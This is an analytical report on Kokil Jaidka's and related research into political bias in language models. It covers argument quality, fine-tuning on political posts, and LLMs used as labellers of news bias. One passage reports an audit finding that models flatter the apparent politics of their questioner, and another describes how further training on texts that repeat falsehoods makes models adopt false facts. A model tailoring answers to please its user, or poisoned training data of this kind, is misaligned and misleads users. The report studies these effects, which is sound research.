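# Kokil Jaidka's research on political bias in large language models

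## Jaidka's work and the meanings of political bias

Kokil Jaidka is an associate professor at the National University of Singapore (NUS) who works on computational communication, a field that uses computer programs to measure how people communicate, mostly online. She builds models of language to do this and is particularly interested in how social media shapes political behaviour. She holds a doctorate in information studies from Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, according to NUS WING, a language-processing group at NUS. She also spent three years at Adobe Research and two at the University of Pennsylvania. Much of her earlier political research concerns political talk, including Twitter campaigning in India's 2014 general election and Twitter users' replies to members of the US Congress. She also audits platforms, studying from outside how a site's design and algorithms affect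 what people see and write. These audits have covered local news on Google News and "shadowbans", in which a platform reduces an account's reach without telling its owner.

Since 2023, many of her papers have dealt with large language models (LLMs), such as those behind ChatGPT. These programs are trained on large amounts of text to continue or answer text. A prompt is the text a user gives a model to get an answer. Researchers audit a model the way they audit a platform, by giving it chosen inputs and measuring its outputs, without needing to see inside. They can also change a model by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a smaller, chosen set of texts.

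### Four things that go by one name

Researchers use the phrase "political bias" for several things besides favouring the left or the right, which is what people will probably take it to mean when they hear that a chatbot is biased. Measuring one kind of bias is a poor way to estimate the others. In *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs*, OpenAI tested its own models and found that when they showed bias, they most often expressed personal opinions, covered the sides of an issue unequally, or answered the user with charged language that escalated the exchange. By that standard, OpenAI estimated that less than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses showed any sign of political bias.

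*Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) reports that GPT-5, an OpenAI model from the same generation, scores well to the left of centre on a standard political questionnaire. This result is very different from OpenAI's but compatible with it, because OpenAI's percentage is calculated over all ChatGPT responses, including those unrelated to politics, while the questionnaire contains only political statements and asks for a position on each.

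The questionnaire measures partisan lean, a systematic tilt of a model's answers toward one party or one side of the left-right divide. The 2026 audit tested six models on the 62 statements of the Political Compass Test, a popular online quiz, and scored the answers from −2 (left) to +2 (right). All six scored on the left, from −1.23 for DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash to −0.42 for Llama 4 Maverick. On 293 survey questions that clearly divide Democrats from Republicans, every model's answers were closer to the Democrats' on 75 to 82% of the items. The tilt also changed with the asker's apparent politics. The models moved right when the prompt presented the asker as a conservative Republican, eight times as far as they moved left for a progressive Democrat. "Systematic" in the definition therefore has to mean systematic under a stated kind of prompt.

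None of these scores measures how a model would argue a case. A model could have a partisan lean and no other political bias. For example, it could agree with every left-wing statement on the quiz, yet write equally careful briefs for and against a wealth tax, keep a civil tone in both, and sort newspaper articles as accurately as a trained human coder.

A model's partisan lean on one test may not carry over to another. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) compared 66 models' answers to Smartvote, a Swiss policy questionnaire, with the decisions of nine leading models on 48 real Swiss referendums. Models leaned left on the questionnaire, but the nine clustered around the centre on the referendums. A model's position on the questionnaire also did not predict the direction of its votes. The correlation was −0.25, where 1 means that the two rankings match and 0 that they are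 unrelated. With nine models, that figure is very rough. It counts against a strong positive link, but it is no evidence that left-leaning models vote right.

Political bias can also mean unequal quality of argument, where a model makes a better case for one side than the other, regardless of which side it picks. For example, a model asked for the case for raising the minimum wage might cite wage studies and address the objection that employers will cut jobs, but write only two vague sentences when asked for the case against. The same model could decline every item on a political quiz and so show no partisan lean. OpenAI's "asymmetric coverage" is similar, though coverage can also be lopsided within a single answer.

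To detect the inequality, a researcher needs pairs of prompts that differ only in the side to be argued, and a single measure of quality for both answers. One possible measure is deliberative quality, meaning how well a political message gives reasons, engages with the other side and stays civil. Jaidka studied this before she worked on LLMs. For *Developing A Multilabel Corpus for the Quality Assessment of Online Political Talk* (2022), she took a random sample of Twitter replies to members of Congress, had them labelled for their deliberative characteristics, and tested how well standard machine-learning programs could predict the labels.

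Political bias could also be defined by persuasiveness, which can give the opposite result. Jaidka, Ceolin and colleagues (2021) studied conversations between Wikipedia editors in *WikiTalkEdit*. Editors were more likely to make changes after feedback that contained evidence and criticism, but less likely to be in a good mood afterwards. Sia, Jaidka and colleagues (2022), in *Offer a Different Perspective*, modelled which arguments win in online and staged debates. In most settings, their predictions were more accurate when the model assumed that the winning argument was further from the opinion holder's starting point. A language model could therefore be equally polite to both sides and still argue much more persuasively for one of them.

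Political bias can also mean the political habits a model picks up from its training text. For example, a model fine-tuned on angry replies to politicians of both parties may start insulting both parties equally often. Its score on a political quiz may not change, its arguments for the two sides may be equally bad, and it may still sort the news the same way.

Two models voted No on 83 to 94% of the Swiss referendum proposals, at similar rates for progressive and conservative ones. A left-right score would miss this aversion to change. For the Mistral and Llama models, the language of the question changed the answer on 42 to 50% of the votes, and the changes did not match the actual divide between German-speaking and French-speaking Swiss voters. Vote counts can't show whether such habits come from training text. Testing that requires changing the training text and checking whether the behaviour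 changes with it, which fine-tuning makes possible.

Slant can also enter when a model judges texts that other people wrote. In LLM labelling, a language model replaces human coders in sorting texts into categories, and its labels are slanted if its mistakes run mostly in one direction. *A Multifaceted Analysis of Social Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) tests for this with news articles already labelled left, right or centre. It drops the centre articles, which leaves 4,232 on elections, 421 on race and racism and 1,136 on immigration, and has each model classify every remaining article as left, centre or right. "Centre" is therefore always a wrong answer, and one can count whether a model gives it more often for left-wing or right-wing articles. A model that labelled a third of the left-wing articles "centre" but hardly any of the right-wing ones would be treating left-wing writing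 as normal. The same model could still score in the exact middle of a quiz about its own opinions and argue both sides of any question well.

Slanted labels matter beyond the news, because researchers now use models as judges in audits of bias. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026) used a panel of LLMs to rate the political neutrality of two encyclopedias, one of them written by an LLM, and the choice of judge materially affected the result. When judges disagree, they can't all be right, but the disagreement alone doesn't show which of them is slanted. The study had not yet compared its ratings with those of human annotators.

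Label slant is easy to confuse with media bias, which is slant in the news itself, through choice of words, emphasis or omission, whether or not it favours a party. A model can detect media bias very well and have no slant of its own. Several of Jaidka's papers are about media bias. For example, Vargas, Jaidka and colleagues (2023) collected 6,191 sentences of Brazilian news in *Predicting Sentence-Level Factuality of News and Bias of Media Outlets*, with expert labels for factuality and bias. The biased news sentences tended to be longer and more emotional than the factual ones.

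Besides these four meanings, political bias can mean alignment with particular countries. *A Multifaceted Analysis* measures this by comparing models with national delegates on 5,602 roll calls of the United Nations General Assembly between 1946 and 2012.

### Which of these Jaidka has studied

Her studies bear on three of the four meanings. *"Reasoning" with Rhetoric* (2024), the study behind the Counterfire collection, concerns the quality of argument. It examines the trade-off between style and evidence in counter-arguments, which are replies meant to change the mind of someone who has stated a view. *Incivility and Rigidity* (2024) examines fine-tuning for political argument, and so concerns habits from training text. MediaSpin (2024) analyses bias in news headlines, which relates to the question of labels.

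Each of these measures needs a further comparison before it can show political bias in a model. Argument-quality scores are evidence of unequal treatment only when someone compares the scores for opposing sides. To find a left-right difference in incivility after fine-tuning, researchers have to break the results down by party. Labels that mark headlines as biased can show a slant in the labeller only if someone checks them against a trusted standard.

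Jaidka's studies do not address political bias in the sense of partisan lean. Other researchers carried out the best-known audits of it, including David Rozado, who wrote the Manhattan Institute's *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems*, and Motoki, Pinho Neto and Rodrigues (2023), who found that ChatGPT favoured the Democrats in the US and Labour in the UK.

### Her publication record

Two public lists of Jaidka's papers include no audits of whether chatbots lean left or right. The longer list, *Kokil Jaidka* on the bibliography site CSAuthors, has 96 papers from 2010 to October 2025. The other list is her page in the ACL Anthology, an archive of computational linguistics research, and its latest entry is also from 2025.

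A few titles suggest such an audit. *Auditing Counterfire* (2024) is an earlier title of the study of counter-arguments. *Quantify the Political Bias in News Edits* (2023) is about bias in news. *"Thinking" Fair and Slow* (2024) is about bias in what LLMs write. Jaidka and her co-authors tested whether prompts that make a model reason step by step lead to fairer text, and found that the more complex prompts lowered the average bias. But the paper's summary describes bias in general terms and doesn't mention a left-right scale.

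These two lists have gaps, so an audit published in a communication journal or a preprint from 2026 could be missing from both. CSAuthors mostly covers computer science and leaves out Jaidka's 2023 *Journal of Communication* article on shadowbans and her 2022 *Political Communication* article on the political landscape of American Twitter.

Some further evidence comes from *Misinformation, Disinformation, and Generative AI*, a February 2025 article by Jaidka, its first author, and twelve colleagues. It sets out the plan for iGyro, an NUS research project on how people create, spread and believe false information. In the only sentence on ideological bias in models, they suggest that tools which let users reason through sources for themselves could help protect fact-checking benchmarks, or standard test sets, from "ideological defaults and social biases". They see these biases in both credible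 news sources and LLM output. Elsewhere they warn that generative AI may present biased information as credible because of its training data, but they don't single out politics.

The article does not measure ideological bias in models. For bias in news, Jaidka and her colleagues cite two papers that she co-wrote. For bias in LLMs, they cite Rozado's 2023 audit of ChatGPT, a 2023 article by Lucas Gover on political bias in LLMs, and a 2024 paper on social biases by Yan Liu and others. Jaidka is not an author of any of these three. If she had already published an audit of her own, she would probably have cited it here. The journal accepted the article in August 2024, so its references can't show whether she has written one since.

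## How language models argue about politics

In Jaidka's studies of political argument, the researchers give the model an opinion to rebut or keywords to write about, then score the text it produces. The scores can show how well the model argues and whether further training changes the way it argues. Because the model does not choose its side, the scores can't show which side it would have picked.

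### Scoring an argument

Both of Jaidka's main studies take their standards from two labels in CLAPTON, her collection of labelled political posts from Twitter and Reddit, which includes the replies to members of Congress. A post shows justification if the writer backs up a claim with facts, links or personal experience. It shows reciprocity if the writer asks other people for their opinions or sources and wants an answer, so rhetorical questions don't count. In the Reddit part of the collection, about 30% of posts show justification and 26% show reciprocity.

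The labels record only whether a feature is present, so a post with a made-up statistic could still count as justified. They also don't record which party the writer favours.

### Replies to ChangeMyView

Jaidka published *"Reasoning" with Rhetoric* in June 2025 with Preetika Verma and Svetlana Churina, who are also at NUS. The paper draws on ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to change their minds. Hua, Hu and Wang had collected 70,000 posts and human replies from the forum in 2019 for Candela, an older program that writes arguments. Candela had matched each post with relevant passages from a database of 12 million articles from sources such as Wikipedia, the *New York Times* and the *Wall Street Journal*. Verma, Jaidka and Churina randomly sampled 2,000 of these posts, along with their matched passages.

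Each prompt contained the post, the evidence and one of three instructions. The plain version told the model to use the evidence and be convincing. The reciprocity version told it to ask questions that draw out the user's opinions. The justification version told it to report or check facts, find common ground, and give personal or statistical evidence with references.

One post argued that parents who refuse to vaccinate their children should have to sign a form accepting responsibility if the child dies. The evidence given to GPT-3.5 Turbo included the fact that about 1% of US parents get exemptions. Under the plain instruction, the model replied that the cause of a child's illness is hard to establish and that some parents can't afford vaccines. Under the reciprocity instruction, it asked what should happen if the child had an allergic reaction to the vaccine. Under the justification instruction,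 it opened with the principle that compulsory vaccination violates personal freedom instead of a fact it had received.

The researchers used GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o from OpenAI, Google's PaLM 2, Anthropic's Claude Haiku, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Koala-13B, an open model built on an earlier Llama. They also fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and Koala on 70,000 ChangeMyView posts and replies, separate from the 2,000 test posts. They did not fine-tune PaLM 2 because in about 10% of cases it argued for the post instead of against it. The resulting collection, Counterfire, has 38,000 counter-arguments according to the published abstract, but the published method section still gives the preprint's figure of 32,000.

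Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, rated replies for content, grammar, logic and overall effectiveness on a five-point scale from "poor" to "flawless". According to the preprint, they rated 100 replies from each version of each model, with eight ratings per reply. The published averages for overall effectiveness are as follows.

| Model | Plain | Justification | Reciprocity |
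|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 3.53 | 3.52 | 3.34 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, fine-tuned | 3.19 | 3.22 | 3.25 |
| GPT-4o | 3.24 | 3.39 | 3.37 |
| Llama 3.1 | 3.33 | 3.25 | 3.19 |
| PaLM 2 | 3.28 | 3.31 | 3.29 |
| Claude Haiku | 3.29 | 3.29 | 3.21 |
| Koala-13B | 3.04 | 3.06 | 2.81 |
| Koala-13B, fine-tuned | 2.18 | 2.21 | 2.15 |

Candela's own replies averaged 2.91. Oddly, GPT-3.5 Turbo did better than GPT-4o, a newer and generally stronger model. The preprint already had ratings for GPT-3.5, Koala and PaLM 2, so the workers probably rated the newer models later. If so, different raters could explain a gap of 0.1 or 0.2 between the older and newer models.

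The style instructions made little difference to these ratings. According to the abstract, people prefer stylised counter-arguments to "the original outputs". For GPT-3.5 Turbo, this is true if the originals are Candela's replies, but not if they are GPT-3.5 Turbo's own plain replies, which scored as high as its justification replies and higher than its reciprocity replies. The models also didn't always follow the style instructions. One PaLM 2 reply about the risks of couchsurfing got one of the highest content scores in the study, 4.12, but the researchers note that it doesn't appear to follow its reciprocity instruction.

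Raters scored both models lower after fine-tuning on real Reddit replies, Koala by almost a full point. Some of the fine-tuned replies were garbled, including one that reads, in full, "it depends on who the people and the - what the 's are".

### Comparison with human replies

The researchers compared human replies only with those of GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model with the best ratings. Each survey respondent ranked four replies to a ChangeMyView post, one by a human and three by the model, from most to least persuasive. The survey produced 10,000 rankings from 1,879 US respondents. On average, respondents found the human replies more persuasive. Human replies in the reciprocity style had a mean rank of 2.24, against 2.93 for the model's (lower is better), and those in the justification style had 2.19, against 2.56.

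By these averages, the model's justification replies did better than its reciprocity replies. According to the preprint's commentary on the same four numbers, however, people preferred reciprocity. The human advantage is clear either way, but it is unclear which of the two styles did better. The survey measured which reply people judged persuasive, and a reply can seem persuasive without changing the reader's mind.

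The human replies were less polite and more specific than the model's, and made fewer claims. They also contained 12 kinds of agreement and 12 of disagreement, while none of GPT-3.5 Turbo's three styles had more than 4 kinds of agreement or 6 of disagreement. The researchers counted these with a scheme that Emily Bender and colleagues had devised for Wikipedia discussions, which covers moves such as praising, doubting and dismissing. They suggest that this variety may be why people found the human replies more persuasive, but they did not test this by adding or removing such moves.

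*AI Argues Differently* (2025), another study of ChangeMyView, found a similar contrast when it compared human arguments with those of three LLMs. The models' counter-arguments were more respectful, more positive and closer to textbook standards, but their vocabulary was less varied. They also stayed closer to the style of the original post than human replies did. If that holds generally, a model might be more hostile when answering a hostile post, so anyone comparing how it treats left-wing and right-wing posts would have to control for the posts' tone.

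### What Counterfire leaves open about political bias

The study treats its posts as political but doesn't count how many are. The examples it prints include affirmative action, a livable wage and the pay of congressional staff, but also couchsurfing and ethical egoism. It reports scores by model and style but not by the ideology of the post, so the scores can't show whether any model argued better against conservatives than against progressives.

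The researchers have released the data and code, so others could sort the posts by ideology and compare the scores. The survey also asked respondents whether they agreed with the original post, which would help to separate the quality of an argument from how welcome it was. But unequal scores would not prove that the model was biased. Its replies relied on the passages that Candela's search had found, and if the database held better material against one side, even an impartial model would write better replies against that side. *Dynamic Knowledge Integration for Evidence-Driven Counter-Argument Generation with Large Language Models* (2025) found that giving models live material from the web made their counter-arguments significantly more relevant, persuasive and factual.

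Verma, Jaidka and Churina assumed that the search step worked perfectly, and advise checking the replies for accuracy before training a model on them. They also warn that ChangeMyView threads may have been in some models' original training data. All the models date from 2024 or earlier, and the comparison with human writers used only GPT-3.5 Turbo. The finding that people argue more persuasively may therefore not hold for current models.

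### Training a model on political talk

Fine-tuning on Reddit replies lowered Counterfire's ratings, but the ratings don't show what the models learned from those replies. Churina and Jaidka looked at this more closely in *Incivility and Rigidity*, presented at the LREC language-resources conference in May 2026. They fine-tuned three versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, one on Reddit posts, one on Twitter posts and one on both.

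The Twitter posts were replies to 536 members of Congress. The Reddit posts came from 636 political threads on ChangeMyView, which has strict moderators and asks users to give reasons. Among posts labelled for reciprocity, 43.9% of those from Twitter and 29.5% of those from Reddit were uncivil. Among posts labelled for justification, the rates were almost the same, at 20.6% on Twitter and 22.1% on Reddit. The paper's description of the Twitter set as high in incivility and the Reddit set as low therefore fits only the posts labelled for reciprocity.

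To get comparable texts, the researchers took posts they had kept out of the training data and extracted the ten most characteristic words or two-word phrases from each. They prompted the models to write a political argument around these keywords in the justification or reciprocity style. They gave the same task to GPT-3.5 Turbo without fine-tuning, using either the instruction alone (zero-shot prompting) or the instruction and a few example posts (few-shot prompting). Some prompts also told the model to be polite.

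They scored the results with the Perspective API, an automatic tool from Jigsaw and Google. It estimates, from 0 to 1, how likely a reader is to find a text toxic, respectful, compassionate or curious, among other things. They used the human posts as the baseline.

| Source of posts | Measure | Human posts | Few-shot prompting | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | Toxicity | 0.180 | 0.064 | 0.210 |
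| Reddit | Respect | 0.582 | 0.557 | 0.520 |
| Twitter and Reddit | Toxicity | 0.187 | 0.073 | 0.176 |
| Twitter and Reddit | Respect | 0.480 | 0.538 | 0.440 |
| Twitter | Toxicity | 0.194 | 0.082 | 0.180 |
| Twitter | Respect | 0.381 | 0.520 | 0.348 |

The largest effect is between the last two columns. Without fine-tuning, GPT-3.5 Turbo was much less toxic than the people whose posts it imitated. After fine-tuning on any of the three sets, its toxicity was two to three times as high and close to the human level.

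Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on human posts also made it disagree about as strongly as people did. The researchers had an LLM score each text from 0 to 12 for how strongly it opposed another view, and the scores agreed almost perfectly with those of human annotators. Zero-shot and few-shot replies scored between 0.9 and 1.8, while the fine-tuned models scored between 7.7 and 8.2 and the human posts about 8.

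### Safer but more rigid?

Churina and Jaidka conclude that training on Reddit produced safer but more rigid arguments and that training on both platforms made the model more adversarial and toxic, but their scores support only part of this.

The Reddit-trained model was the most respectful of the three and acknowledged other views most often, while the Twitter-trained model was the most prone to personal attacks and incoherence. But the Reddit-trained model also had the highest overall toxicity, 0.210, and was less respectful and compassionate than the Reddit posts themselves. The paper calls this drop in quality unexpected. It reports that the model's toxicity was 0.8 standard deviations higher than the human posts', which would be a large effect, but the averages and standard deviations in its table give about 0.2.

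The researchers call the Reddit-trained model rigid because they read its arguments as formal and constrained. No score in the study measures rigidity directly. They attribute the rigidity to training on a narrow kind of text, which they say reduces a model's range. That may be right, but the counts of argumentative moves are too small to settle it. In roughly 50 texts from each model, the Reddit-trained model cited an outside source alone 11 times and the Twitter-trained model once, and another table in the paper gives different counts.

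The claim about mixed training is the weakest. The model trained on both platforms had a toxicity of 0.176, the lowest of the three fine-tuned models and slightly below the human posts. All three were more toxic than GPT-3.5 Turbo without fine-tuning. The paper prints one of the mixed model's hostile texts, which accuses other users of being paid Russian bots, but one example can't show that mixing the sources made things worse.

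Instructions to be polite reduced open attacks and spam but left sarcasm and incoherence largely unchanged. In one case the model proposed to "start a conversation and share ideas" about accountable government, then added hashtags calling a politician a crook and demanding her removal. The researchers recommend few-shot prompting for hostile settings like Twitter and fine-tuning where people need structured, civil argument. The scores support the first recommendation better than the second, since few-shot prompting also gave far lower toxicity on Reddit.

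This is still good evidence that a model can pick up political habits from its training text, but weaker evidence about which feature of the text is responsible. The Twitter and Reddit posts differ in length, format, moderation and number as well as civility. By the researchers' word count, 77% of the Reddit posts were political, compared with 48% of the Twitter posts. A more controlled test would be to train one model on civil replies and another on uncivil replies from the same platform.

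The study reports no difference between left and right because, as the paper states, it analyses rhetoric, not ideology. Researchers could look for a difference by training one model on replies to Democrats and another on replies to Republicans. The study also covers only English and one model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, which dates from the early days of ChatGPT. The researchers chose it partly because larger, newer models often refuse to engage with adversarial content. Those models might therefore resist the same training or show its effects differently.

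### False claims in further training

Further training can also change what a model treats as true. In *Layer of Truth*, a preprint first posted in 2025, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026) paired well-established facts with plausible falsehoods, such as Paris and Marseille for the capital of France. They then trained four Qwen2.5 models further on texts that repeated 52 of these pairs in many styles, and varied the share of texts that gave the false answer. The models preferred the falsehood in 5 to 9% of cases when 10% of the texts gave it, in 27 to 33% when half did, and in over 55% when at least 90% did. The share of unclear answers hardly changed, so the models were mostly replacing the true answer with the false one rather than becoming less sure. The training texts contained only these facts and falsehoods, so the percentages don't carry over to ordinary training data, where any one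 claim is a tiny fraction of the text. The models were also small, with at most 7 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), and the Qwen2.5 series dates from 2024. The experiment doesn't measure partisanship, because it requires questions with verified answers, and a question like whether taxes should rise has none.

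## Language models as labellers of biased headlines

*The MediaSpin Dataset* (Verma and Jaidka, 2026) presents a collection of news headlines that were edited after publication. The researchers used GPT-3.5 Turbo to label how the edits changed the headlines' bias. Jaidka's studies of argument and fine-tuning test the language model itself, whereas this one uses a model to study the news. Its results describe media bias, which need not favour a party, and the model's own political bias matters only if it skews the labels.

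### From an edit to a label

The headlines come from NewsEdits, an archive of 1.2 million news articles and their 4.6 million revisions. Verma and Jaidka selected 78,910 pairs of original and edited headlines from five outlets across the political spectrum. The Washington Post supplied 76% of the pairs, while Fox News and Rebel News, the two right-wing outlets, together supplied less than 7%.

For each pair, GPT-3.5 Turbo received both headlines and a list of the words added and removed. The prompt gave an example of each of 13 types of bias, such as changing "protest" to "riot" for spin. For every type, the model had to answer whether the edit added the bias, removed it or did neither, and name the word or phrase responsible.

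In one pair of headlines about used cars, the original reports vehicles with "fatal flaws" at auction. The edited version asks whether the reader is buying at such an auction and warns that ignorance "could kill you". Both headlines describe the cars as dangerous, but the second presents the danger as a threat to the reader, and the edit is labelled as adding sensationalism.

Verma and Jaidka call seven of the types subjective, because they concern wording and tone, and six objective, because they concern evidence and selection. The table shows how often the model reported each type and, where the paper gives a figure, how often human reviewers agreed with it.

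| Type of bias | Group | Added | Removed | Human agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensationalism | Subjective | 6,673 | 768 | 100% |
| Subjective adjectives | Subjective | 19,089 | 1,633 | 100% |
| Mudslinging | Subjective | 1,963 | 1,009 | 97.5% |
| Spin | Subjective | 6,085 | 1,549 | 95% |
| Word choice | Subjective | 17,893 | 3,550 | not given |
| Opinion presented as fact | Subjective | 6,000 | 1,302 | not given |
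| Mind reading | Subjective | 279 | 71 | not given |
| Omission | Objective | 4,413 | 9,442 | 80% |
| Unsubstantiated claims | Objective | 5,145 | 908 | 75% |
| Flawed logic | Objective | 20 | 2 | 72.5% |
| Slant | Objective | 33,669 | 3,242 | not given |
| Story choice and placement | Objective | 4,567 | 604 | not given |
| Missing source | Objective | 1,425 | 1,430 | not given |

Edits add bias about four times as often as they remove it, according to these labels. Omission is the main exception, probably because an edit that adds a detail also fills a gap. Verma and Jaidka advise against using the data to infer journalists' motives, because an edit may reflect routine copyediting, legal review or a developing story.

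### The human check

Two co-authors, presumably Verma and Jaidka since the paper has no others, reviewed 509 of the model's labels, aiming for 20 cases of added bias and 20 of removed bias for each type. They agreed with the model on 432 (84.9%). The paper also gives 84.9% as the agreement between the two reviewers, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.67 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Agreement with the model and agreement between reviewers are different quantities, and it is unclear which one the kappa describes. Agreement was higher for added bias (87.7%) than for removed bias (82.0%).

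The model did best when the bias was in a visible word, such as a loaded adjective. Omission and unsubstantiated claims are harder to judge, because the reviewer may need facts that are in neither headline. The biggest gap in the results is the lack of a separate agreement figure for slant, which the model reported in almost half of all pairs. Slant is also one of the types closest to political bias, since the prompt's example of it is highlighting only the negative aspects of a story. The totals imply that agreement averaged about 80% over the six types without a figure. The 84.9% figure is not the accuracy for the whole dataset, because the reviewers checked similar numbers of each type, while slant is far more common than mudslinging in the full data.

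The model's most common error was to report that an edit had added a bias when it had removed one. The paper's example of opinion presented as fact may be such a case. As printed, the original headline quotes a central bank calling the euro "irreversible", and the edited one drops the quotation and describes a bond plan. The edit is labelled as adding the bias. Yet Verma and Jaidka later cite the dropped phrase as the opinion, so either the label is backwards or the two headlines are in the wrong columns. Errors of this kind inflate the count of added bias, but the reviewers accepted too many of those labels for errors to explain the whole four-to-one ratio.

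### Three uses of the data

Verma and Jaidka first counted how often edits added or removed references to each country. They subtracted removals from additions, multiplied the result by the logarithm of one plus the total, and scaled the scores to run from −1 to +1. The United States had the highest score, 1, with 5,025 additions and 4,851 removals. China followed with 0.733. Belgium had the lowest score, −0.709, mostly because editors replaced its name with "EU" or "Europe".

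The scores make small differences look large. Additions were 60% of the edits involving Iran, which scored 0.481, compared with 51% for the United States. Verma and Jaidka also warn that edits may help to silence populations affected by conflict. They mention that editors removed the Palestinian Territories but never added them, though this rests on a single edit, which is too little to show a pattern. However, the counts don't use the bias labels, so a partisan labeller could not have distorted them. Verma and Jaidka used a different model, GPT-4o-mini, only to help clean up the place names.

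The second use was automatic detection. Verma and Jaidka fine-tuned DeBERTa-v3-small, a small language model suited to classification, to tell biased pairs from unbiased ones. They used 14,415 pairs with subjective bias and 10,788 with objective bias, and matched each set with an equal number of other pairs, so guessing would be right half the time. The classifier was right in 77.3% of cases for subjective bias and 77.4% for objective bias. When it had to detect individual types, it did better on sensationalism than on omission, with F1 scores of 0.71 and 0.52. (F1 combines the share of true cases found with the share of reported cases that are correct, and 1 is perfect.)

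These scores measure how well one model reproduces another's labels. GPT-3.5 Turbo labelled the test pairs as well as the training data, so a classifier that learned a partisan slant from the training labels would score higher by repeating it.

The third use was in a study of engagement on X, formerly Twitter, which covered 180,786 news-related tweets from 819 consenting American users, 66% of them Democrats and 25% Republicans. Of these tweets, 97,719 were labelled subjectively biased and 41,883 objectively biased, and a tweet could be both. Tweets with subjective bias had about 9% more likes, 4% more replies and 18% more retweets than other tweets from the same account. For objective bias, the figures were about 9%, 5% and 30%.

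Comparing tweets within an account rules out the explanation that people with many followers share more biased news. Topic could still explain the result, because the regressions don't control for it. A story about a scandal, for example, may attract both loaded wording and retweets. Verma and Jaidka don't report separate results for Democrats and Republicans, so the study can't show whether either group responds more to biased headlines.

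### Could the labeller's own lean distort the labels?

Since MediaSpin's labels don't refer to any party, a labeller could introduce a political lean only by making different errors on headlines about different parties. Suppose editors add the word "corrupt" to one headline about a Democrat and another about a Republican, with equally little evidence. A labeller that reported mudslinging in the first headline but not the second would make the news look more hostile to Democrats than it was.

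There is evidence that GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model MediaSpin used, makes uneven errors when labelling political bias. In *Investigating Bias in LLM-Based Bias Detection*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2024) asked it to label news articles as left, centre, right or uncertain. One of their test sets has a left-wing, a centrist and a right-wing article on each of 1,022 events. The model labelled 60.5% of the left-wing articles "center", a larger share than of the right-wing ones, and recognised right-wing articles much more reliably. Lin and colleagues conclude that the model leans left and so mistakes left-wing writing for neutral. But they also found that left-wing articles in this set tend to place their slanted sentences late, which may have made the slant harder to detect. On some topics, the pattern was reversed.

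Newer models show a different pattern. Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, had 26 models rate 1,063 news articles from −3 (far left) to +3 (far right). On average, the ratings were 0.26 points to the left of the reference labels, and 24 of the 26 models erred in that direction. Errors were larger on articles from right-wing outlets (1.6 points) than on articles from left-wing outlets (1.0). The models rated 2% of far-right articles correctly, compared with 19% of far-left ones, but judging by the number of ratings, the set had only three far-left articles.

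A tendency to choose "centre" when unsure explains some of this shift. The right-wing articles in the set were further from the centre than the left-wing ones, so a model that answered "centre" every time would have an average error of about −0.09, a third of the actual figure. The reference labels may explain more of the shift, because they were assigned to whole outlets. A neutral weather report from a right-wing site is therefore labelled right-wing, and a model that calls it neutral is counted as making an error to the left.

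The 26 models in the 2026 audit did not include GPT-3.5 Turbo, and the two studies disagree about which side's slant models miss. Researchers therefore can't correct MediaSpin by assuming a fixed political lean. They also can't infer the labeller's errors from its answers to political questionnaires, because such answers did not significantly predict labelling errors in the audit. With only 26 models, though, that test could easily have missed a moderate link.

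A model may also recognise slant and still prefer it. In *Through the LLM Looking Glass*, Kennedy, Imani and colleagues (2025) had seven open models write articles from a Democratic and a Republican perspective on 1,000 political topics. Each model then chose the article it preferred, without being told which perspective each was written from. All seven chose the Democratic article more often, from 52% of the time for Cohere's Command R to 76% for Microsoft's Phi-4. In a separate test on economic articles, the models correctly picked the neutral text out of three 68 to 85% of the time.

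Kennedy and colleagues also asked the models which article was less biased, a question more relevant to labelling. On political topics, the answers followed the models' preferences fairly closely. This could be because a model's politics affected its judgement of bias, or because its Republican articles really were more slanted, and Kennedy and colleagues leave the explanation open. The models wrote the articles themselves, so the experiment has no independent measure of how biased each side's article was.

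Vallejo Vera and Driggers (2025), in *LLMs as annotators*, avoided this problem by changing only the party a text was attributed to. They took 200 statements on immigration from Austrian election manifestos and had four models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo, label each as positive, negative or neutral towards immigration. Attributing a statement to the Greens made a positive label 13.9 percentage points more likely than when no party was named. Attributing it to the far-right Freedom Party made a negative label 17.2 points more likely. The effect was larger than among human coders, and it persisted when the researchers instructed the models to ignore the party.

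A party's name can help a model interpret an ambiguous sentence, so using it is not always a mistake. But GPT-3.5 Turbo can change its label when only a name changes, and headlines often contain names. Vallejo Vera and Driggers found no systematic difference between parties on 200 statements about less divisive topics, so the risk for MediaSpin is probably greatest in headlines about divisive subjects like immigration.

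In MediaSpin, edits that add or remove the word "Trump" are slightly more likely to have a bias label. The correlation is 0.12 for objective bias, the highest of any word listed, and 0.09 for subjective bias. Editors may have introduced more bias into these headlines, or GPT-3.5 Turbo may have reacted to the name, but the labels alone are not enough to tell which.

### What the checks rule out

In the human check, the reviewers agreed with every sensationalism and loaded-adjective label they examined, which is good evidence that GPT-3.5 Turbo made few false reports of these types against either side. MediaSpin also has the model compare two versions of one headline, so if both name the same politician, the name's effect on the label should partly cancel out. This protection is weaker when the edit adds or removes the name.

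But the reviewers checked only cases where the model reported a bias, so they could not find any biases it missed. A labeller could correctly report every exaggerated headline about Democrats, ignore half of those about Republicans, and still get 100% agreement. The paper also doesn't break down the 77 disagreements by party or outlet. Even if it did, there would be very few cases for each type of bias.

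The review may also have overstated the model's accuracy. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara ran an experiment with 350 annotators on subjective labelling tasks. People who saw a model's suggestions tended to adopt them, and the model then scored better against the resulting "human" labels. Verma and Jaidka say that the two reviewers worked independently, but don't say whether they could see the model's answers. The same concern applies to *Media Bias Detector* (2025), a tool for tracking news coverage whose developers had people check the model's labels instead of labelling the articles separately.

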